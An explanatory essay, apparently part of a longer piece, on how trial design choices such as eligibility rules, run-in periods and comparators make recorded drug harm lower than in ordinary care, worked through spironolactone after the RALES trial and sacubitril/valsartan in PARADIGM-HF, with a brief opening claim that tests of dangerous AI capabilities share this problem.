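# How clinical trial design lowers recorded drug harm, and the same effect in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

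## How a trial's design changes the harm rate it records

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to a new drug or a comparator, which may be a placebo (a dummy treatment) or another drug at a stated dose, and then count what happens in each group. Regulators use these counts to decide whether to license the drug, and doctors later use them to judge how often it will harm their patients.

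The harm rate a trial records depends on the drug, who took it, at what dose, for how long and against what comparator. Even if a company makes these design choices openly and for good reasons, and runs and reports the trial without error, patients in ordinary care may suffer more harm than the trial recorded. Doctors and statisticians have argued over such cases in heart failure, high cholesterol, chronic pain, arthritis and psychosis. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone do serious damage have the same problem, because the testers also choose the participants, the effort and the comparison.

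### From patients to a rate

A trial follows a protocol, the document that fixes its aims, design and statistics in advance. Regulators and drug companies agree common rules through a body called ICH. Under its international standard, *Good Clinical Practice*, the protocol should set out the doses and the rules for changing them, the other medicines participants may take, how long follow-up lasts, and how and when staff record harms.

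Candidates must first meet the eligibility criteria, the written rules on who may enter. Some trials then add a run-in period, in which all candidates take the drug or all take a placebo, and researchers drop some of them. Researchers use a placebo run-in mainly to find people who do not take their tablets or do not return. In an active run-in, everyone takes the real drug, so researchers also drop people who cannot tolerate it. Researchers then assign the remaining candidates by chance to the drug or the comparator, a step called randomisation. Staff treat and follow both groups for a set period and record the adverse events.

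An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. A broken wrist counts, even in the placebo group. A serious adverse event is one that is fatal, life-threatening or disabling, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or is a birth defect. ICH also tells investigators that they should usually treat an event as serious if it may need intervention to prevent one of those outcomes.

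Because these definitions leave out causation, the count in the drug group includes both harm from the drug and illness that participants would have had anyway. The comparator group gives an estimate of that illness. Two common measures compare the groups' event rates. The risk difference is the drug rate minus the comparator rate, and the relative risk is the drug rate divided by the comparator rate. If 6% of people on the drug and 2% of people on placebo have an event, the risk difference is 4 percentage points and the relative risk is 3.

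Now suppose the participants fall into groups that differ in risk. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each group's share of the participants, adding up to 1. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the groups' event rates on the drug, and c₁, c₂ and so on their rates on the comparator. Then:

Rate on the drug: D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Rate on the comparator: C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Both are weighted averages. The shares are the same in both lines because randomisation balances the two arms on known and unknown characteristics, apart from chance differences. The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) gives this balance as the reason to randomise. Eligibility criteria and run-ins change the shares. They can change D substantially even if every d stays the same, and a group with a share of zero adds nothing to D however high its own rate. Dose and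 length of follow-up change the d's and c's themselves. For example, a nine-week trial cannot record a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Removing people at high background risk

Suppose a drug triples everyone's risk of some event. In a population with a background risk of 2%, the rate on the drug is 6% and the risk difference is 4 points. If the entry rules exclude frailer patients, so that the background risk among those admitted falls to 1%, the rate on the drug is 3% and the risk difference is 2 points. The relative risk is 3 in both cases because D/C is an average of the groups' relative risks, weighted by each group's share of the comparator events, and every group's relative risk is 3.

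Trial designers also use this arithmetic to make benefits easier to detect. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) gives the example of a drug that halves mortality. The drug cuts deaths from 10% to 5% in high-risk patients and from 1% to 0.5% in low-risk patients, so the absolute benefit is ten times as large in the high-risk group. If a drug prevents heart attacks but causes kidney failure, a trial can therefore record a large absolute benefit and a small absolute harm by recruiting people at high risk of heart attacks and excluding people at high risk of kidney failure.

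This assumes that the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. If it instead adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk, lowering the background risk from 2% to 1% leaves the risk difference at 4 points but raises the relative risk from 3 to 5. The pattern depends on the drug and the harm, and trials that exclude high-risk patients usually cannot show which one applies.

Trial participants can have a much lower background risk than patients in ordinary care. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* (Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) compared 110 trials of one family of blood-pressure drugs with 56,036 patients in Wales who had started similar drugs in ordinary care. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate of emergency hospital admission or death among the Welsh patients was 4.23 times the rate of serious adverse events in standard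 trials. The ratio was no lower, at 4.76, for trials that admitted only people aged 60 and over.

Serious events were about as common in the control arms as in the treatment arms, so these figures reflect the people in the trials and are almost no evidence of harm from the drugs. Hanlon and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose because the trials under-reported serious events or because some of the Welsh patients were taking the drugs for other diseases. The gap stayed much the same when they left out patients with diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease. If the gap is real, a drug that raised serious events by the same factor in both populations would cause over four times as many extra events in ordinary care as in the trials. The data could not show whether the drugs do raise serious events by the same factor in both.

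### Removing people whom the drug harms

Some people are at ordinary risk until they take the drug. Removing them lowers the risk difference and the relative risk together.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a 50% risk of an adverse event on the drug and the other 900 have a 2% risk. On placebo, all 1,000 have a 2% risk. If everyone took the drug, 50 of the susceptible people and 18 of the others would have an event, a total of 68. Now suppose an active run-in finds and removes 80 of the 100 susceptible people.

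| | All 1,000 people | The 920 left after the run-in |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people | 100 | 20 |
| Expected events on the drug | 68 | 28 |
| Event rate on the drug | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Event rate on placebo | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Risk difference | 4.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Relative risk | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Without the run-in, the drug causes one extra event for every 21 people who take it, compared with one for every 96 after the run-in. The placebo rate stays the same because susceptible people have no more events than anyone else while taking placebo. The 80 missing people therefore can't be detected from the randomised data, only from the run-in records.

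Harm recorded during a run-in can be hard to interpret. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, every candidate took a drug during an open run-in before randomisation. Some died, and without a control group it was unclear how many deaths were due to the drug rather than the recent heart attack. For a follow-up trial of another drug, ethmosin, the investigators randomised the run-in itself against placebo. They stopped the trial early after nineteen people died on the drug and one on placebo. The FDA's enrichment guidance describes this case alongside that of carvedilol, a heart-failure drug whose run-ins excluded patients who could not tolerate it, including some who died. Carvedilol helped the patients who went on to randomisation, but in the agency's judgement the run-ins made it "seem better tolerated than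 it would actually have been" in patients starting treatment.

Eligibility criteria also lower the recorded harm rate when they exclude people whom doctors already expect to react badly. Randomised withdrawal trials filter participants more strictly, because everyone first takes the drug and only those who do well are randomised to continue it or switch to placebo.

A placebo run-in may remove people who tend to report symptoms, but it cannot detect a reaction to the drug. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, followed 2,573 medically eligible people through a run-in for a trial of calcium and vitamin D. Most took placebo, but some of the women took calcium. Twelve per cent failed the run-in, two-thirds of them because they took fewer than 80% of their tablets. People who blamed the study tablets for a symptom had 12 to 29 times the odds of failing. Many of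 them would presumably have reported symptoms in either arm of the trial, so excluding them probably lowers the background rate more than it lowers the drug's own effect.

The two comparisons of how much run-ins change recorded harm across many trials are both inconclusive. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O’Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 cardiovascular trials with a run-in to 111 without one. Participants on the drug stopped treatment because of adverse events 1.22 times as often as controls in the run-in trials and 1.19 times as often in the others. Given the uncertainty in the matched comparison, run-ins could still have cut this relative risk by up to 15%. The analysis also pooled placebo run-ins with active ones, which ought to have different effects.

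Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues (2019), in *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia*, found lower odds ratios (a measure similar to relative risk) in trials with a run-in than in those without, at 2.8 versus 3.5 for drowsiness and 1.4 versus 1.6 for death. They concluded that run-ins may have led to underestimates of the risks. But only a handful of the 35 trials lacked a run-in, and the interval for drowsiness in those trials was wide, from 1.2 to 10.7. Only two trials gave the drug itself during the run-in, so the study provides little evidence about active run-ins, where the arithmetic predicts the largest effect.

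### Comparing the drug with something harmful

A trial can also record a drug's event rate correctly and still make the drug look safe, if the comparator causes the same harm. Suppose again that 6% of people on a new drug have some event, against 2% on placebo. If the trial instead compares the new drug with an older one, and 6% of people on that drug also have the event, the risk difference is zero and the relative risk is 1. If the older drug is given at double the dose and 9% of people on it have the event, the new drug appears to prevent a third of the cases.

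In its guideline on control groups, the FDA asks readers of trials that compare two drugs to consider whether the one that looks less well tolerated was "used at too high a dose". It adds that a convincing claim of better safety may require testing several doses of the comparator. The comparison also favours the new drug if many of the patients have already failed on the older one.

The choice of what to count can also change the harm rate a trial records. Drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack reduce deaths but increase bleeding in the brain, so a more powerful drug might lead to fewer deaths than an older one but more deaths and disabling strokes combined.

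An active comparator is often the right choice, because withholding a proven treatment from sick people can be unethical, and a patient who has to take one of two drugs needs to know how they compare. But a drug that causes no more harm than an older one may still be unsafe. A finding of no difference in harm also means little unless the trial could have detected one. The FDA treats this ability as critical when a trial sets out to show that a drug does not raise a risk.

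### Why researchers filter patients, and what the result applies to

The most obvious reason trials exclude people is to protect those the drug is likely to hurt. Another is to improve adherence, meaning whether participants take the treatment. In the 1960s, American hypertension researchers gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce, during a run-in period before randomisation. They randomised only people whose urine glowed at two visits in a row. The Physicians' Health Study dropped about a third of its candidates after an 18-week placebo run-in and then reported 90% adherence over five years.

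Poor adherence lowers a trial's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect that exists. Analysts keep people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so a person who stops the drug in the first week still counts in the drug group and dilutes the result. In the FDA's worked figures, a trial in which only half the participants can respond to the drug needs four times as many people as a trial of responders alone, and one in which a quarter can respond needs sixteen times as many. The multiplier is one over the square of the share who can respond.

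In ASCEND, a large trial run by post, more than 40% of the eligible people who entered the placebo run-in never reached randomisation. Including them would have meant a "catastrophic loss of statistical power", according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*. A trial in which 40% of participants took none of their tablets would need about 2.8 times as many people to keep the same power. Researchers have to remove poor compliers before randomisation. The FDA does not accept removing them afterwards, because people who take even a placebo faithfully have different outcomes from people who do not.

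Trials do not always explain why they filter patients. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* examined 34 run-ins, nearly all in industry-sponsored trials, and found 15 with no stated main purpose. Some exclusions are also unnecessary. Cancer trials often turn away patients who score badly on performance status, a rating of how well someone manages daily activities. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported on new FDA guidance that questions rigid cutoffs, since the cancer itself may have lowered the score and treatment could raise it.

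A trial with a run-in can still show whether the treatment caused the difference between the randomised groups (internal validity), because the participants who remain are still randomised. It may not show whether the same difference would appear among the people who will take the drug (applicability). According to the FDA, enrichment generally leaves a trial's conclusions sound for the population studied, and the main concern is how far they apply beyond it.

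In the invented example, 3.0% is the correct rate for people who have already completed the run-in, and 6.8% for people about to take their first tablet. Defenders of run-ins can fairly reply that doctors also avoid the drug in patients who look unsuitable and stop it in those who react badly. This argument is strongest when the reaction is mild and reverses on stopping the drug, and when doctors actually apply the trial's rules. It is much weaker when the first sign of intolerance is death, as it was for some people in the ethmosin run-in.

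## Spironolactone for heart failure: patients excluded for kidney disease and high potassium

A trial's entry rules protect later patients only if doctors follow them when they prescribe. After 1999, many doctors began prescribing spironolactone for heart failure because a large trial had shown that it saved lives. The trial had excluded people with severe kidney disease or high blood potassium, and very few participants developed serious potassium problems. By 2001, hospitals in Ontario were admitting heart-failure patients for high potassium at more than four times the 1994 rate. Researchers in one region of Scotland looked for the same rise and did not find it. Comparing the two results helps to show how much of the harm came from treating people the trial would have excluded, and how much from high doses and too few blood tests.

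### How the drug raises potassium

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys keep sodium and release potassium into the urine. Patients therefore lose more salt, which helps in heart failure because the body tends to accumulate it. They also keep more potassium. The University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010) describes this mechanism and adds that doctors have long known about the potassium problem. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can disturb the heart's rhythm and cause sudden death. Researchers studying the drug mostly count 5.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) as high and 6.0 as serious.

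ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure, reduce the amount of aldosterone the body makes. In a patient who also takes spironolactone, that drug blocks the aldosterone that remains. Kidney disease adds to the risk of high potassium because damaged kidneys filter less blood and clear less potassium. Age has a similar effect. *Spironolactone therapy in older patients* (Butler, 2002) notes that older people's kidneys filter less and their bodies secrete less aldosterone.

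### The RALES trial

Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) reported the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study, or RALES, in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*. Searle, which made the drug under the name Aldactone, sponsored the trial, according to MDedge's *Spironolactone's Heart Failure Benefit Outweighs Hyperkalemia Risk*. The investigators randomly assigned 1,663 people with severe heart failure, 822 to spironolactone at 25 mg a day and 841 to placebo. Almost all were already taking an ACE inhibitor.

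Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of spironolactone's US label, lists the entry rules. The investigators excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0, a creatinine level above 2.5 mg/dL (about 220 micromoles per litre), or a recent 25% rise in creatinine. The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so a high blood level suggests kidney disease.

These limits were meant to protect patients, since a drug that makes the body retain potassium could kill someone whose kidneys can't get rid of it. They weren't especially tight. Butler treats a creatinine above 150 micromoles per litre as a usual sign of kidney impairment, and RALES admitted people well above that. The median participant's kidneys cleared 57 ml of blood of creatinine per minute, roughly half the rate of a healthy young adult. So the investigators studied people with moderately weak kidneys and excluded only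 those whose kidneys were weakest.

They also controlled the dose. People who could not tolerate 25 mg a day dropped to 25 mg every other day, and those who did well could go up to 50 mg after eight weeks. The mean dose at the end was 26 mg. Staff measured potassium and creatinine about six times in the first year (every four weeks for 12 weeks, then every three months) and every six months after that.

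The investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean follow-up of 24 months, because the benefit was clear. By then 46% of people on placebo had died, compared with 35% on spironolactone, or about one death prevented for every nine people treated. The relative risk of death was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Ten per cent of men on spironolactone reported breast pain or swelling, compared with 1% on placebo.

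Pitt and colleagues called the incidence of serious hyperkalaemia "minimal" in both groups. A later review, *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, reports 14 cases on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, a risk difference of about half a percentage point and a relative risk of about 1.4. With only 24 cases, the 95% interval for the relative risk is roughly 0.6 to 3.2, so RALES could not have ruled out a tripling of the risk even among the people it admitted.

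*Hyperkalemia*, a review of the condition, cites pooled trials of spironolactone and related drugs in over 16,000 people with heart failure or a recent heart attack. High potassium developed in 9.3% of people on the drugs, against 4.3% on placebo. Spironolactone also raised average potassium in RALES. *Incidence, predictors, and outcomes related to hypo- and hyperkalemia* (Vardeny, Claggett and colleagues, 2014), a reanalysis of the trial, reports a mean level after one month of 4.54 on spironolactone and 4.28 on placebo. A rise of that size does no harm to someone who starts at 4.3, but RALES excluded people who started above 5.0, who have much less room for an increase.

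Relias Media's *Some question study results on spironolactone treatment for CHF* reported an early challenge from Belgian physicians, who argued that ordinary heart-failure patients were much older than the people in the trial. They pointed out that older people can have impaired kidneys despite a creatinine level that looks normal. (A person with little muscle produces little creatinine, so the level stays low even when the kidneys clear it badly.) Pitt replied that nine of the 24 people with high potassium had diabetes and four were 80 or older, and that the two treatment groups did not differ significantly.

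This reply does little to settle the matter. People with diabetes made up 22% of the participants but 38% of the cases, which, if anything, suggests that the risk was concentrated in sicker people. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and they do not cover people who never entered the trial.

### What happened in Ontario

Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription claims to hospital records from 1994 through 2001 for more than 1.3 million Ontario residents aged 66 or over. In a time-series analysis, they used the earlier trend to estimate how many events to expect and counted any above that number as excess. Their main results concern people who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

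In this group, the spironolactone prescription rate was 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994, rose immediately after RALES was published, and reached 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Between 1994 and 2001, admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that there were 560 extra admissions (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 extra deaths in hospital (27 to 120) in 2001.

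In Ontario, between 1994 and 2001, spironolactone prescriptions rose by about 115 per 1,000 patients and admissions for high potassium rose by 8.6 per 1,000. By crude division, that is one extra admission for every 13 extra prescriptions. In RALES, one in 59 people on the drug had a potassium reading in the serious range over two years, a less severe outcome than admission. Even if spironolactone caused only a quarter of the extra Ontario admissions, people taking it were admitted about as often as RALES participants had a serious reading.

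A time series has no control group, so other changes in treatment over the same years could account for part of the rise. Doctors who had read about the risk of high potassium may also have tested for it and recorded it more often. But the timing fits RALES well, the mechanism is well understood, and the lower end of the interval is still 285 extra admissions in a single year.

Juurlink and colleagues also found no significant fall in heart-failure readmissions or in deaths from all causes after RALES. Spironolactone may still have helped ordinary patients, because the study was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. If an extra 11.5% of patients took the drug and it cut each one's risk of death by 30%, deaths in the whole group would fall by about 3.5%, which year-to-year variation could easily hide.

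### Kidneys, doses and blood tests

Ontario patients could have had worse kidneys, higher doses or fewer blood tests than RALES participants. Prescription claims and admission records do not contain laboratory results, so the Ontario data can't separate the effects of these differences, though evidence from elsewhere helps somewhat. Juurlink and colleagues recommended closer monitoring and "more judicious use" of the drug.

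Doctors prescribed spironolactone outside the trial's limits. Masoudi and colleagues examined the records of US Medicare patients hospitalised with heart failure before and after RALES (summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*). Prescriptions rose sevenfold, and according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 31% of the patients who received the drug had a creatinine or potassium level that would have kept them out of the trial.

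People with kidney disease are more prone to high potassium. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* compared patients with chronic kidney disease who did and did not take the drug. Users were hospitalized for high potassium at a rate of 54.8 per 1,000 person-years, against 18.6 for non-users, and their adjusted risk was about three times as high (95% interval 2.4 to 4.2). The RALES counts work out to only 8 or 9 serious high-potassium readings per 1,000 person-years on spironolactone. The comparison is loose because the kidney patients were not all being treated for heart failure, and doctors rather than chance decided who took the drug. Still, the gap is large, and a good part of it comes from the kidney patients' higher background rate, as expected when a trial excludes high-risk patients.

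The same kidney study found that higher doses were associated with more admissions. The University of Dundee's account suggested that Canadian patients may have had "quite big doses" without careful monitoring, but gave no Canadian dose figures.

Follow-up testing was patchy in at least some places. Of 840 people prescribed spironolactone for heart failure in the Maryland veterans' health system, 34% had no follow-up blood test within three months, and in about half of those cases the doctor had never requested one. Potassium reached 6.0 or more in 6% of patients, against 1.7% of those on the drug in RALES. But the veterans were also older than the RALES participants and had weaker kidneys, and some would not have met the trial's entry limits, so the effects of poor testing and poor selection are hard to separate here too.

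ACE inhibitors are the one risk factor that can't explain much of the gap, because about 95% of RALES participants were taking them. The trial's results therefore include the effect of combining them with spironolactone, at least in people with adequate kidney function.

### The Scottish comparison

In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), Wei, Struthers and colleagues tested the Ontario finding in Tayside, a Scottish region whose linked health records cover about 400,000 people. Before the study, they believed Tayside managed the drug better. Unlike the Ontario researchers, they had laboratory results as well as prescriptions and admissions.

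| Heart-failure patients on ACE inhibitors, recently in hospital | Ontario | Tayside |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone use, start of comparison | 34 per 1,000 (1994) | 198 per 1,000 (early 1999) |
| Spironolactone use, late 2001 | 149 per 1,000 | 701 per 1,000 |
| Harm counted | Admission for high potassium | Blood potassium above 6.0 |
| Rate of harm, start of comparison | 2.4 per 1,000 (1994) | 99 per 1,000 (early 1999) |
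| Rate of harm, 2001 | 11.0 per 1,000 | 69 per 1,000 (late 2001) |

Use of the drug in Tayside was far higher than in Ontario and more than tripled in under three years, yet the rate of serious potassium readings fell, reaching 29 per 1,000 by 2007. Hospital admissions for high potassium among all spironolactone users stayed at two or three per quarter in the quarters that Wei and colleagues cite, with no significant trend. A doubling could go unnoticed in counts this small, but a rise on Ontario's scale would probably have shown, given how much more of the drug was in use.

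Wei and colleagues credited careful monitoring. Mild hyperkalaemia (potassium between 5 and 6) became more common but serious hyperkalaemia did not, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 people whose potassium passed 6.0 between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped the drug and another 6% reduced the dose.

Between early 1999 and late 2001, the number of blood tests and the number of patients on the drug both roughly doubled, so the average was about five creatinine tests per patient per half-year at both dates. Doctors in Tayside were apparently testing often before RALES and continued to do so as use of the drug grew. This was more testing than the RALES schedule required, although the Tayside count includes hospital tests, and a few very ill patients can account for many of those. Payments that encouraged British family doctors to do such tests began only in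 April 2004, so they may have contributed to the later increase but not to this one.

The other explanation, low doses, fits the data less well. Tom MacDonald, the study's senior author, attributed the result partly to "thoughtful prescribing of lower doses". But from 1994 to 2001, about half of the study's heart-failure patients took more than 25 mg a day, and 24% took more than 50 mg, the highest dose allowed in RALES.

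A published reply to Wei and colleagues argued that the two studies were not comparable. The Ontario researchers studied only older people and considered confounding factors in some detail, whereas the Tayside analysis included younger patients and did not adjust for confounding. The reply also cited the Tayside paper's finding that 76% of heart-failure patients whose potassium passed 6.0 had earlier had a creatinine above 220 micromoles per litre, almost exactly the RALES limit. On this reading, RALES would have excluded most of the serious cases in Tayside.

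That is probably a little too strong. Wei and colleagues counted a high creatinine at any time before the potassium reading, so some patients may have had acceptable kidney function when they started spironolactone and lost it afterwards, as patients in RALES could also have done. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring had closed the gap between trial and practice. In late 2001, 6.9% of the Tayside heart-failure group had a potassium above 6.0. In RALES, 1.7% of people on the drug had a serious reading over two years. More frequent testing will find more high readings, but I would not expect that to explain a fourfold difference.

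The Tayside and Ontario studies are easier to reconcile if patient selection and monitoring affect harm at different stages. Giving spironolactone to people with poor kidney function raises the number whose potassium climbs to a dangerous level, and frequent testing then catches many of them before they need to be admitted to hospital. Tayside had many high readings but few recorded admissions, while Ontario had many admissions. Current advice in *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists* is to measure potassium within a week of starting spironolactone or changing the dose, to keep testing regularly, and to reduce the dose or stop the drug if the level is too high.

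Too much fear of the drug can also harm patients. Vardeny and colleagues found that people on spironolactone in RALES died at a lower rate than those on placebo at every potassium level, and the benefit held at least until potassium exceeded 5.5. Wei and colleagues cite a hospital registry in which fewer than a third of eligible heart-failure patients received a drug of this type between 2005 and 2007. For those patients, the harm rate in RALES was probably about right. Doctors who assumed the Ontario rate would have withheld a treatment that prevents about one death for every nine people who take it over two years.

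### How often trials leave out sicker patients

Trials commonly exclude sicker people, though spironolactone might be an unusual case because its main danger is so closely tied to one organ. A 2021 study of blood-pressure drugs by Hanlon and colleagues summarised four earlier studies that had applied the entry rules of 24 trials to patients in ordinary care. For most of the trials, between 50% and 100% of patients would have been ineligible. This was true even of trials designed for older adults, where frailty, multiple illnesses and long lists of medicines were associated with being ineligible.

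A comparison that put the rate of serious events among Welsh patients at over four times the trial rate suggests that raising the minimum age does not fix the problem. Trials restricted to people aged 60 and over had 1.76 times the serious event rate of standard trials. But patients of similar age outside the trials were also at higher risk, so the ratio between the two groups was no lower. An 80-year-old who is well enough to attend trial visits and takes few other medicines may be much healthier than the average 80-year-old on blood-pressure tablets.

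Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022) then extended the method in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* to 483 drug trials with 636,267 participants, for 21 conditions. They inverted the ratio, dividing the number of serious events observed in the trials by the number expected from Welsh patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. A ratio below 1 means trial participants had fewer serious events than ordinary patients.

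The ratio was below 1 for 18 of the 21 conditions, and clearly below 1 for 12. The median was 0.60, for chronic lung disease. Dementia had the lowest ratio, 0.27 (0.17 to 0.44), so serious events in those trials occurred at about a quarter of the rate in ordinary care. The three conditions with ratios above 1 all had wide intervals. Most conditions show some gap, but the gap for blood-pressure drugs in the earlier study, equivalent to a ratio of about 0.24, looks like an extreme case.

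The ratio varied a lot within conditions. For type 2 diabetes the pooled ratio was 0.46, but some trials came close to 1, and many of these had deliberately recruited people with kidney disease or high cardiovascular risk. So trial designers can recruit patients with realistic risks when they try.

Other illnesses explain part of the gap. Hanlon and colleagues used each person's medicines to count long-term conditions in the 125 trials for which they had individual records. Serious events became more common as the count rose, both in trials and in ordinary care. Adjusting for the count moved most ratios closer to 1 but left most of them below it. Some of the remaining gap may come from frailty, which a list of medicines measures badly, and from investigators passing over eligible people they expect to drop out. Better care inside trials could also prevent some admissions, and companies may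 under-report events. The Welsh comparison group included everyone with the condition, even people no doctor would have given the drug, which probably exaggerates the gap.

More direct evidence comes from psoriasis registries, which follow patients after they start treatment. Two studies cited by Hanlon and colleagues split registry patients by whether they would have qualified for a trial, and found fewer serious events among those who would have qualified. This approach avoids comparing a Welsh hospital system with trials in many countries, but it covers only one disease.

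As with the blood-pressure trials, these ratios compare the background risk of two populations and do not measure the harm a drug does. If a drug multiplied everyone's risk by the same factor, a ratio of 0.60 would mean about 1.7 times as many extra events per patient in ordinary care as in the trials, and the dementia ratio would mean nearly four times as many.

A ratio close to 1 also gives little reassurance, as RALES illustrates. Heart failure was not among the 21 conditions, but 46% of the RALES placebo group died within about two years, so counting all the patients' admissions and deaths might well have given a ratio near 1. Yet the investigators had excluded the patients whose potassium was most likely to reach a dangerous level, and a count of all serious events would be a poor way to detect that.

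## Sacubitril/valsartan for heart failure: patients who could not tolerate the drug removed before randomisation

The RALES investigators used blood tests to exclude the people whom spironolactone was most likely to harm. In PARADIGM-HF, a later and much larger heart-failure trial, the investigators first gave every candidate the new drug, a combination of sacubitril and valsartan that Novartis sells as Entresto. After about a month, they randomised only the people who could still take it at the full dose. The drug reduced deaths compared with an established treatment. But about one in ten people who started it left before randomisation, roughly two-thirds of them because of an adverse event or an abnormal test result. The harm rates recorded after randomisation do not include the people who left.

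Valsartan, an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), blocks the action of angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and triggers the release of aldosterone. Sacubitril blocks neprilysin, an enzyme that breaks down natriuretic peptides, hormones that widen blood vessels and make the kidneys excrete salt. The combination therefore lowers blood pressure in two ways. These actions also cause its common harms, which are low blood pressure, worsening kidney function and, as with spironolactone, high potassium. PARADIGM-HF compared the combination with enalapril, an ACE inhibitor that acts on the same hormone system as valsartan and causes many of the same harms.

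### From enrolment to randomisation

PARADIGM-HF recruited 10,521 people from 1,043 centres in 47 countries, according to MDedge's *A new class of drugs for systolic heart failure*. Novartis gives most of the entry rules in *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's US label. Candidates had to have symptoms of heart failure, an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 40% or less, and at least four weeks of treatment with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. The investigators excluded people with a systolic blood pressure below 100 and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, people whose kidneys filtered less than 30 ml of blood a minute, adjusted for body size, or whose potassium level was above 5.2.

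The four-week rule by itself excluded anyone who had reacted badly to an ACE inhibitor and given up such drugs. It must also have kept out most people with a history of angioedema, a sudden swelling of the face, tongue or throat that ACE inhibitors sometimes cause, since doctors stop the drug when it happens. The label forbids giving sacubitril/valsartan to anyone who has had angioedema on an ACE inhibitor or an ARB.

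Everyone who qualified then stopped their existing ACE inhibitor or ARB and went through two single-blind run-ins. Single-blind normally means that the patients did not know which drug they were taking but the staff did. In the first run-in, patients took enalapril at 10 mg twice a day for a median of 15 days. Those who tolerated it then took sacubitril/valsartan, at 100 mg twice a day and then 200 mg twice a day, for a median of 29 days. The investigators randomised the 8,442 people who finished both run-ins, 4,209 to sacubitril/valsartan and 4,233 to enalapril.

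During the enalapril run-in, 1,102 people (10.5%) permanently left the trial. A further 10.4% of those who started sacubitril/valsartan left during the second run-in. Novartis lists kidney trouble, high potassium and low blood pressure as the most common adverse events that led people to leave in both run-ins. Each led between 1.3% and 1.8% of the people in that run-in to leave. The table compares these losses with those after randomisation. The two run-in denominators come from *Incidence, Predictors, and Outcomes Associated With Hypotensive Episodes Among Heart Failure Patients* (2018), a later analysis of the trial, and the other figures come from the label.

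| Stage | People who started | Median length | Stopped because of an adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enalapril run-in | 10,513 | 15 days | 5.6% |
| Sacubitril/valsartan run-in | 9,419 | 29 days | 5.9% |
| Randomised to sacubitril/valsartan | 4,203 | 27 months | 10.7% (450) |
| Randomised to enalapril | 4,229 | 27 months | 12.2% (516) |

The investigators had good reasons to do this. Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016) write in *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* that the run-in was meant to ensure that patients could tolerate both drugs in the short term. The investigators wanted to compare the drugs at doses known or expected to work, and the comparison would have been weaker if many patients had quickly stopped taking one of them. Patients were also giving up a treatment known to prolong life, so it made sense to find out early, under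 close supervision, who could not manage the switch.

Novartis's label describes both run-ins immediately before it lists the harms. It warns that because of this design the rates are "lower than expected in practice", but does not estimate how much lower.

### Counting the people who stopped during the run-in

The label's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people who started sacubitril/valsartan would have stopped it because of an adverse event. Of the 9,419 who started, 5.9%, or about 556, did so during the run-in. If all 8,442 people who reached randomisation had continued on the drug, and had then stopped at the recorded rate of 10.7%, about 903 more would have stopped. The total would be about 1,459 of 9,419, or 15.5%, which is about 45% higher than the 10.7% that the trial recorded after randomisation.

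During the run-in, 5.9% of people stopped sacubitril/valsartan because of adverse events in about a month. After randomisation, people spent a median of 24 months on the drug, and an average of less than 0.5% a month stopped for the same reason. More than a third of all the stops in this estimate therefore happened in the first few weeks, when the drug is hardest to take. A patient or doctor who reads only the randomised results would miss that period.

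The 15.5% estimate could be too high or too low for ordinary care. The run-in had no control group, so some of the 556 would have fallen ill or had a bad blood test on any treatment. The investigators also raised everyone to the full dose within weeks, whereas a doctor can keep a patient who feels faint at a lower dose for a while. After randomisation the trial also allowed lower doses, and 42% of the people on sacubitril/valsartan had their dose reduced at some point.

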